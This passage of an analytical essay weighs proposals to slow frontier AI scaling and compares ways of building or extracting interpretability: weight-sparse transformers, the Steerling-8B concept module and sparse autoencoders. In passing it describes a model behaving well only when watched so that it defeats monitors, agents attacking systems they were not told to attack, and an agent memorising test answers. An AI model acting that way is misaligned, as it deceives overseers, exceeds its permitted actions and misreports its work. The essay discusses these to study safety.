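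In the meantime, Pachocki says, OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but OpenAI decides when that commitment applies. Constantin points out that the essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day as a report that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. A company can want everyone to slow down and be unwilling to do it alone without contradicting itself. Still, OpenAI's behaviour that week is little evidence of how it would act under a mandatory standard.

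### Whether safety requires understanding

The case for waiting holds only if safety requires understanding, extra time would produce that understanding, and enough developers would wait. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. People can agree that restraint is sometimes necessary and still doubt that anyone can evaluate the risk well enough to say when.

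The Chinese business site Huxiu published a reply to Pachocki that disputes the need for understanding, titled *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us". The article argues that a system isn't uncontrollable just because nobody can explain it, since people choose the loss function, the data and the optimiser, and can switch the training off. It also argues that saying AI is "grown" shifts responsibility away from those who build it.

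The distinction is sound, but control over training does not guarantee control over what the trained model does. OpenAI had all of those means of control when its agents attacked systems they had not been told to attack. But Amodei's account of the incident does not establish that interpretability would have prevented it, and tighter containment might have been enough.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) offers a more general alternative, which is defence in depth. No single insight will make AI safe, on this view, so developers should combine many imperfect protections, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Suppose that three protections each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only

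0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one action in a thousand. None of the three has to involve an understanding of the model's internal computation. But if a model can tell when people are watching and behaves well only then, it may defeat tests and monitoring together, and the combined rate could be close to one in ten again. Interpretability would be valuable here because it might fail for different reasons.

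So the strict position, that no developer should scale without understanding its models, goes further than these arguments justify. Pachocki's position is easier to defend because he asks for confidence in safety and leaves open where it comes from. The drawback is that a developer could meet that standard without being able to explain its model at all.

### Whether time would produce understanding

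Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and used it for alignment.

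His earlier forecasts imply a longer wait for interpretability in particular. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares his estimate of five to ten years with forecasts of human-level general-purpose AI as early as 2027. Counting from 2025, the reliable scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years too late if the 2027 forecast is right. AI assistance may shorten that wait, but it also shortens the time to more capable models.

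Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports a slowdown but doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The group also estimates from its model that the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain little time. Even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model of events that have not happened. But even if they were considerably wrong, the delays would still fall short of the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

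The strongest argument that waiting would be unproductive is that safety research may itself need better models. Pachocki is counting on automated alignment researchers, and says OpenAI puts building them ahead of making its models better at mathematics. A halt to scaling would also delay their development. Huxiu calls the plan circular because it uses a system that people don't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it, though it concedes that scientists have used poorly understood tools before. The charge of circularity is too strong, because people can sometimes check a result that they could not have found themselves. For instance, they can alter a model's activations and see whether an AI-written explanation predicted the effect. The difficulty is with claims that they can't check so easily, such as a claim that a model will keep its values in situations it has never encountered.

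If better models make better researchers, the most productive time to stop is just before the models become dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recommends something like this for a world without a global pause. The leading safety-minded companies would "burn the lead", using whatever lead they have over their rivals for alignment research with systems at the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that stopping late is a bad idea in general. In Westover's analogy, a driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, even knowing where it is, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

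Delaying AI would also delay its medical benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Those deaths would be close to certain, whereas the catastrophe that the delay is meant to avert might never have happened anyway.

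Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the harm from regulating AI too heavily is "minuscule" beside the harm from regulating it too lightly, and that a society which paused AI would be unlikely to forget about it forever. The comparison can be made explicit. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy N years' worth of AI's benefits, and that waiting d years lowers its probability by Δp. Waiting is then worthwhile if

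Δp > d / N

For a delay of one year and a loss of a hundred years of benefits, the probability has to fall by more than one percentage point. Anyone who counts the lives of future generations will choose a much larger N, so a tiny reduction is enough. But Δp could also be zero, if the delay produces no useful research, or negative, if a less careful developer takes the lead. Grace answers the worry about lost benefits but does not address these two possibilities.

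### A bar that nobody can measure

A rule that makes developers wait until their models are safe requires a way to tell whether a model is safe. Westover, who also wants AI development to slow down, considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model will neither cause harm nor escape human control, and must halt if it fails. He objects that nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.

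Lifland accepts that disputes over such judgements are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment, but still wants governments to have the power to block a model. Otherwise, companies would make the same uncertain judgements about their own products. Amodei would add an administrative process to guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions. Such a process can make officials give reasons and hear appeals, but it can't supply a missing measurement. Amodei wrote in 2025 that lawmakers would not know what to require. The change since then, if any, is that he now thinks the danger justifies acting on rough standards.

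Other limits are much easier to check. An inspector can verify that a company waited 60 days, or that it stayed under a cap on computing for AI research, the limit Lifland and Westover's group prefers. But neither limit depends on what the company has learned. A developer that didn't study its model at all would have to wait the same 60 days as one that understood its model unusually well. Simple limits like these can provide more time, but someone would still have to decide when enough had passed.

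### Stronger models for defence

Even Pachocki sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly. He says that people will need "powerful, aligned AI for defense" to guard infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and devise new kinds of protection (quoted in Willison, 2026). Attackers need to find only one weakness. If a careless laboratory, a hostile government or a thief obtains a model that finds weaknesses faster than the defenders' models do, the defenders will have made the attack easier by holding back. Amodei likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

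Pachocki qualifies his own argument by saying that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Huxiu finds this inadequate, arguing that someone who says both that his company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will, in practice, act only on the first.

How much the defence argument justifies depends on who the attackers are. If every frontier developer stopped at the same level, they would no longer supply attackers with better models, and defenders could use the time to repair systems with the models they already had. The argument is strongest when some developers would not stop, so it is largely a version of the argument from rivals. It also assumes that the defensive models are aligned, but in the incident that alarmed Amodei, the attacking agents came from one of the laboratories that hope to provide the defence.

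### Rivals who may not wait

The US president and the Chinese government have both rejected the calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Trump as saying that the US is ahead of China, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American proposals by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

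Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Huxiu objects that it would keep China from ever catching up. Which of them is right depends on the rule. If the rule makes everyone move more slowly, the gap between leader and follower may last longer, but if it caps capability, the leader stops first and the followers can close the gap. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first kind of rule, and Pachocki's bars are closer to the second. Huxiu has some reason for suspicion, however, because Amodei proposes to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold it back.

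Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, ABC News reports. A single company could therefore wait a few months before a domestic competitor overtook it, and the American companies together could wait perhaps a year. A longer wait would require China's agreement or some way of slowing China down. Lifland thinks a wait of years is necessary, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

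Alexander objects to companies pausing alone with no plan for what happens if the race continues, because they would give up a lead that they might later use for safety. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a pause need not be permanent. A laboratory could stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. This limits the loss and gives rivals a chance to show whether they will reciprocate. Alexander's alternative, a promise to pause if others do, sacrifices less at first, but Irving doubts that it is easier to obtain, since a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Irving's proposal seems the better test of whether coordination is possible, provided that the laboratory can tell that nobody is following before it loses its lead.

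### Rules that leading companies help to write

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. But he rejects the industry policing itself, especially under the guidance of the company he thinks is winning. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Huxiu makes a similar complaint on behalf of Chinese firms and argues that audits and mandatory standards turn an existing industrial ranking into law.

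A plausible mechanism is that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are largely fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can afford far more easily than a new competitor. Investors also did not appear to regard the delay as a serious loss. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though other news may have moved the price.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says that compliance should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes, in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. A company trying to entrench itself would more likely want one national standard and immunity for meeting it.

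Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise standards by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so draws its competitors into that race. Amodei himself admits that a company does not need to be in the lead to raise standards. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. If so, a competitor that copied all of them would still be unsafe.

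## Whether built-in interpretability costs more as models grow

If developers could train readable models at close to the normal cost, they would have less reason to wait for researchers to learn how to interpret unreadable ones. Two groups have trained language models with this aim, with very different results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) estimate that OpenAI's method takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model of similar ability. At Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for making their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, readable as a small fixed offset. Much of the difference comes from how much of the computation each group tried to make readable.

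### Concept bottlenecks and other early designs

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model for classification in 2020. This kind of network first scores each concept on a list named by people, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A network that grades knee X-rays, for example, might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" and use a weighted sum of the scores as the grade. A doctor could then see which finding contributed most to the grade, or correct a wrong score and get a new grade.

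No list of concepts is complete, and later designs gave networks ways around the list. In 2022, concept embedding models relaxed the bottleneck to recover accuracy. In 2024, Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and others extended bottlenecks to generative models, adding a channel of unlabelled concepts for what the named ones missed. Both changes protected performance by letting through more information that people had not named.

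Other researchers have built interpretable models without named concepts. Backpack language models (2023) give each word several learned sense vectors. PRISM (2026) makes each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Users can therefore look up related examples about 500 times faster than with methods that estimate the examples' influence afterwards. According to Madsen and colleagues, all of these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B, so they provide little evidence about costs near the frontier.

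### A circuit with nine connections

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by giving each neuron so few connections that spreading a concept becomes difficult.

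They trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

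A sparse model is still too big to read whole, so the researchers isolated the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes its numbers. A node that is off keeps a constant value, its average over the training text. The algorithm then adjusted the switches to minimise

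task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. The researchers usually looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Those nodes, together with the nonzero weights between them (the edges), form the circuit.

One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the model's first layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another records its type, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to locate the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it closes strings almost perfectly.

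Two checks support accounts like this one. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a harder test. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as though it were flat. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

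On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. But a small circuit can still be hard to separate from its surroundings. The string circuit's four main components have 41 edges, and the task uses 9 of them. For nested lists, the main channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the more complicated circuits without knowing the task in advance.

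In a 2026 test, 17–35% of individual weights in sparse models had an explanation, compared with 5–9% in dense models. This is a large improvement, but roughly two-thirds or more of the weights were unexplained even in the sparse models, which were built to be readable.

### The price of sparsity

Training compute currently grows fivefold each year, so a 100-fold penalty equals 2.9 years of growth and a 1,000-fold penalty equals 4.3 years. The penalty also applies each time the model produces an answer.

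In principle, a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand needs only a thousandth of the multiplications of a dense one, but existing chips can't exploit this. Scattered weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that the fastest units on these chips multiply. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each weight separately to the right place. Gao and colleagues therefore think models of this kind can never run as efficiently as dense ones, though they see room for improvement, for example in reviving the many neurons that go dead during training.

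They did not measure how the penalty changes with scale, so their range could describe a constant multiple or part of a rising curve. When they made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. But they have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability, and training on more text generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss. Frontier developers improve their models by adding both parameters and text, so models built with this method become harder to interpret when scaled the same way.

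Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a readable frontier model this way. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from them which mechanisms to look for in dense models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark. The inefficiency of sparse models matters less when they are used to explain existing models.

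### How Steerling-8B routes a prediction through concepts

Guide Labs leaves the transformer's layers dense and changes only the step between the last layer and the output. The method needed a list of concepts and a large amount of text labelled with them. Guide Labs' labelling system, Atlas, split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model gave the passages about 500 million free-form tags, which Atlas grouped into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to details of technique or tone. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

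Madsen and colleagues showed annotators the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate possible names for it without knowing where the names came from. On 34 concepts, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. The word lists were less clear, as annotators in an earlier round recognised a coherent concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

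The concept module works on h, the list of numbers that leaves the last layer for each token. It estimates how active each concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that estimate by a learned list of numbers for the concept, its embedding. It then writes h as a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the labelled concepts, û is the sum of 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is the residual. The output step multiplies h by a fixed list of weights for each possible next token, so every logit is also the sum of three parts, one each from k̂, û and ε. If "cooking" has an activation of 0.5 and its embedding multiplied by a token's weights gives 3, the concept adds 1.5 to that token's logit. In the later stages of training, the module uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for a token, so a reader doesn't have to go through thousands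 of contributions.

Three additional losses shape this split during training. The first trains the module to detect the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module only has to find a concept somewhere in the passage. If it gives the concept a probability of 0.5 at each of two tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second loss trains the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones miss, and the third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

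The parts always add up to h because ε stands for whatever the concepts miss, so the finished model's output step receives the same numbers it would have received without the split. This exactness is a weak property, since h could also be divided exactly into random pieces and a remainder. The value of the split depends on how small the remainder is and whether the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues discourage a large remainder by dropping parts of it at random during training. By the end of mid-training (a second, shorter training run), the concepts accounted for about 88% of the combined size of the contributions. That figure includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on concepts that people named.

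A strict bottleneck, with no residual, reduced performance much more. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual raised the loss throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday inference, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the strict version lost nearly half of the model's gain over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they did not know how this drop in performance would compound at larger scale.

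In Guide Labs' December 2025 announcement, by contrast, Ismail and colleagues gave a formula with no residual and reported nearly identical learning curves at three sizes for models with and without the module. The two results are hard to reconcile if the earlier models really had no residual channel. As it now stands, the claim of a small fixed penalty is about a bottleneck that information can bypass.

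### What the scaling fits show

Madsen and colleagues compared an ordinary next-token transformer and a diffusion language model, each with and without the concept module. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens and can work on several at once. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. The researchers trained four to six model sizes from each of the four families at each of four compute budgets, then fitted scaling laws to the results. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

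| Model family | Exponent of best loss against compute | Fitted loss floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

With the module, the fitted loss falls faster with compute and approaches a lower limit. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the module improves scaling, and they attribute the steeper slopes to a bias. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up the largest share of the smallest models. At the 10-million scale, the module accounts for about 89% of all parameters and, by the paper's formula, nearly triples the arithmetic per token. The smallest models therefore start with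 an unusually high loss. As the backbone grows, the module's share shrinks and the loss drops quickly, which makes the fitted line steeper.

This explanation is convincing, but it also means that the slopes cannot settle the question the researchers fitted them to answer. Suppose the module doubled the compute needed for training at the low end of the sweep and added almost none at the high end. With an exponent of 0.060, that change alone would lower the loss by about 4% relative to the ordinary model. If the module also worsened the long-run exponent slightly, from 0.060 to 0.058, that would raise the loss by only 0.7% over the sweep's roughly 30-fold range of compute, and the fitted slope would still look better than the ordinary model's. After a millionfold increase in compute, however, the constrained model would need 1.6 times as much compute to match the ordinary model.

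The fitted loss floors are no more reliable. Adding a concept module to a model doesn't change how unpredictable the text is, so the drop from 1.857 to 1.193 nats is more likely to come from a poor fit than from a real difference. The very wide intervals also suggest a poor fit.

Madsen and colleagues also confuse matters by applying the phrase "small, fixed per-backbone offset" to the exponents. A constant overhead factor k would leave the exponent unchanged, but within each pair the intervals for the exponents do not overlap. If one loss falls as C^−0.060 and the other as C^−0.070, their ratio shifts by 2.3% with every tenfold increase in compute. The gap in the fits therefore changes with compute, in this case in the module's favour. k also can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't give the coefficients that show how high each curve lies.

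The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list span a 17-fold range without the module (6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations) and a 31-fold range with it (10^19 to about 3 × 10^20), less than the three orders of magnitude they describe in the paper's summary. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, but they report no otherwise identical model without the module.

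### The evidence from the 8-billion-parameter model

Steerling-8B provides a test of the forecast. Using the small models and a formula that includes a floor, Madsen and colleagues predicted a loss of 2.61 nats. The actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes would have predicted about 2.25, so the formula with a floor was much closer. An error of 0.11 nats is respectable for an extrapolation over a factor of 250. Still, the loss was 4% above the forecast, and at a slope of 0.072, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the compute, or more if the curve is flattening. The forecast also doesn't measure how much the module hurts performance, since every model used to make it had one.

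The training run also had two problems that small experiments had not revealed. A schedule that gradually masked more of the text had looked slightly better than the alternative in a small test. At full scale, the model spent too long training on heavily masked text, and its scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked halfway through training and then fell by about a quarter. Late in the run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to carry overlapping information. Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens repaired most of the damage and raised MMLU accuracy from about 30% to 46%.

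The resulting model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10% of models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is fair as an average, since the mean of the six is 57.8%, but OLMo 2 scored almost 16 points higher, and LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the comparison, scored 10 points higher.

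Steerling-8B beat two older models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but both would be one or two points ahead without GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Mid-training had raised Steerling-8B's score on that test from 14% to 44%. The gap to the newer models was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 51.7–55.4% for OLMo 2, LLaDA and Llama 3.

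These gaps don't show how much the concept module hurt performance, if it did, because the models also differ in data, compute and architecture, and the masking mistake had nothing to do with interpretability. Steerling-8B does show that a model with a concept module can perform about as well overall as open models from a few years ago, which nobody had shown for the earlier designs.

Guide Labs sells this approach through its product Clarity, which serves Steerling-8B to users, so the company benefits if customers believe that interpretability involves almost no trade-off. Madsen and colleagues do publish results that weaken their case, including the failed bottleneck without a residual. The main problem is that their headline claims are more confident than their experiments justify.

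### A fixed library in a growing model

The best argument that the relative overhead falls as models grow is that the interpretability module grows more slowly than the backbone. For a library of fixed size, the module's parameters grow in proportion to the model's width, while the backbone's grow with the square of the width times the number of layers. The module's share therefore falls to about 4% at 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would be below 1% at frontier scale. The extra computation also shrinks as a share of the total. By their formula, it is 3% to 4% per token in Steerling-8B, which is the minimum overhead before counting any loss of quality.

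This holds only while the library stays the same size, and Guide Labs wants it to grow to millions of concepts. The labelled part of the module needs two matrices, each with one number for each pairing of a concept with a position in h. In Steerling-8B, h has 4,096 positions, so 33,732 concepts take about 276 million parameters. A million concepts would take 8.2 billion, as many as the rest of the model. In a model with a trillion parameters and an h four times as wide, a million concepts would take only about 3% of the total. A developer could therefore use a much larger library in a much larger model, but the labelled part's share of the parameters would no longer shrink towards zero.

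Compression can reduce the number of parameters that built-in interpretability adds, but the explanation may then cover less of the prediction. In a small test, Guide Labs made the table of unlabelled concepts about 15 times smaller with no measurable loss of capability. However, the model relied more on the residual, so the concepts' share of the prediction fell from about 90% to 80%.

A larger library also needs more concepts, which Atlas takes from existing documents and from another language model's descriptions of them. If future models learn regularities that no one has described, a fixed library will cover less and less of what they have learned. The developer could then keep the overhead low and let the unlabelled concepts and the residual account for more of the prediction, or keep extending the library and accept more overhead. The fits in the paper don't distinguish between these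 outcomes.

Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves with scale. In their sweep, larger compute budgets brought more accurate detection of concepts, less overlap between the labelled and unlabelled groups, a larger combined share of the prediction for the two groups, and a closer match between concepts and the words they promote. These results count against the fear that large models will learn to bypass the module. But Steerling-8B had mixed results against the forecasts. Its concept share was 0.876, below the 0.915 predicted by the fit against compute. Its overlap score, where lower is better, was 1.55. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by the same fit, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a more detailed fit that treated model size and data separately.

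### What the explanation leaves out

Even a perfect list of concepts would not explain the 32 dense layers before Steerling-8B's module. In the earlier example of an agent that memorises test answers, the module might list "unit testing" and "calendar dates" as the main contributions. Both would be correct, but both would probably also appear if the agent had repaired the function honestly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. A user who wants to know whether the agent cheated needs a concept for cheating, a reliable way to detect it, and some assurance that training has not moved the information elsewhere.

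Weight-sparse circuits come closer to answering such questions because they follow the computation from input to output, as in the quotation-mark example. The two overhead estimates therefore apply to different kinds of explanation. OpenAI's researchers accepted an overhead of at least 100 times to trace simple tasks from beginning to end, while Guide Labs accepted a much smaller but unmeasured overhead to label the inputs to the final step. A developer who cites Steerling-8B as proof that interpretability adds little overhead should specify which kind of explanation they mean.

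The module also lets users steer the model's writing towards a concept by adding that concept's embedding to the model's internal state. At the end of pretraining, this produced the target concept more strongly than a written instruction did, but the text was worse, and the instruction scored higher overall (1.16 against 1.02 out of 2). About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, had no effect at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the score to 1.15, about the same as the written instruction. In a separate ten-billion-token test, adding this training hardly changed benchmark results, so once the module was in place, this requirement could be added with little loss of performance.

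### An experiment that would settle the question

The obvious next step is to train Steerling-8B again without the concept module, on the same data and with the same schedule. The original pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 320 A100 chips, which a frontier developer could easily spare. This pair of models would give the first estimate of k at 8 billion parameters. The loss would have to be measured precisely, because with the diffusion model's exponent of 0.053, a 4% overhead raises it by only 0.2% and a 20% overhead by 1%. The researchers would therefore have to repeat some runs to learn how much the loss varies by chance.

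Measuring a trend would take more than one matched pair, perhaps pairs at four budgets, each ten times the last, starting with models large enough not to distort the slope and ending near the frontier. The developer should run one series with a fixed library and another with a library that grows with the model, and should report the labelled, unlabelled and residual shares separately. If k stayed close to 1 while the labelled share held steady, Guide Labs' claim would be largely right. If k stayed low but the labelled share shrank, the low overhead would be due to the model becoming less interpretable. A strict bottleneck in a few of the runs would show how much capability depends on the residual.

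The larger pairs would also have to go through long reinforcement learning, where frontier models acquire much of their ability and many of their unwanted behaviours. Steerling-8B's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples. Even this milder stage raised the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, though the concepts' combined share of the prediction rose slightly. Reinforcement learning could disrupt the concepts more, since it reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not a concept keeps its meaning. Both models in each pair should therefore train on the same coding and research tasks with the same compute. The researchers would compare the models' success on new tasks, then check whether changes to named concepts still had the predicted effects and whether people could use the concepts to catch cheating they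 would otherwise miss.

Weight-sparse models need a different comparison because their overhead is already known to be large. Researchers could hold average circuit size fixed and measure how much more compute a sparse model needs than a dense one at several levels of capability. If the sparse model always needed 100 times as much, the method would be compute-intensive but usable for small, critical systems. If the multiple kept rising with capability, even the GPT-3-level models that Gao and colleagues hope to build might be out of reach.

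## How much can be explained after training

Analysing a finished model does not change its training run, so the overhead factor for training is exactly 1. The analysis does take compute to build and run the tools and researchers' time to interpret the output, and developers have to repeat it for each new model. Since 2025 these tools have become much better at suggesting what a model was representing when it acted. Progress towards explaining how models compute their answers has been slower, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat a complete explanation as their main goal.

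### Superposition

Early attempts to study networks in the most obvious way, one neuron at a time, had discouraging results. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into shared neurons. Weight-sparse models are designed to prevent this.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent cats, cars and Korean history. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

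cats = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), history = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a concept back by multiplying the two activations by the concept's two numbers, adding the products and treating a negative result as zero. If the text mentions only cats, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two concepts, which counts as zero. If cats and cars appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two concepts reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The packing works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so a researcher who looks at that neuron alone learns very little.

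### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers run the finished model on a large body of text and record the activations h at one layer. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts each h into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each feature and adds them up to reconstruct the activations:

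ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, with a weight set by λ, so that only a few are active at once. Someone then has to work out what each feature means by looking at the passages that activate it most.

In the example above, with b at zero and λ = 0.1, the cat feature at strength 1 reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly with a penalty of 0.1. At strength 0.95, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty 0.095, for a slightly lower total of 0.0975, so minimising the objective leads to a small inaccuracy. The problem is more serious when cats and cars appear together. Using the two correct features gives a penalty of 0.2, but a single extra feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would give a penalty of only 0.1. If the combination is common in the data, training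 will tend to produce a "cat in a car" feature, whether or not the model treats that combination as a unit. A good score on the objective therefore doesn't show that the features are the ones the model uses.

### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can test an autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. On the scaling curve used earlier, with an exponent of 0.060, cutting compute by nine-tenths raises the loss by about 15%. Following a computation through the network requires autoencoders at many layers, which may worsen the predictions further.

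That estimate predates today's models, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind's team, reports that the approximation error "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so the error contains real information and not just noise.

The team had also expected the features to be useful even if the reconstruction was imperfect. It predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe trained directly on the activations. This turned out to be mostly false. One study found autoencoders better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English. They also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. They have, however, helped researchers find things nobody was looking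 for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a data set for it and use a simpler method.

### Tracing a single answer

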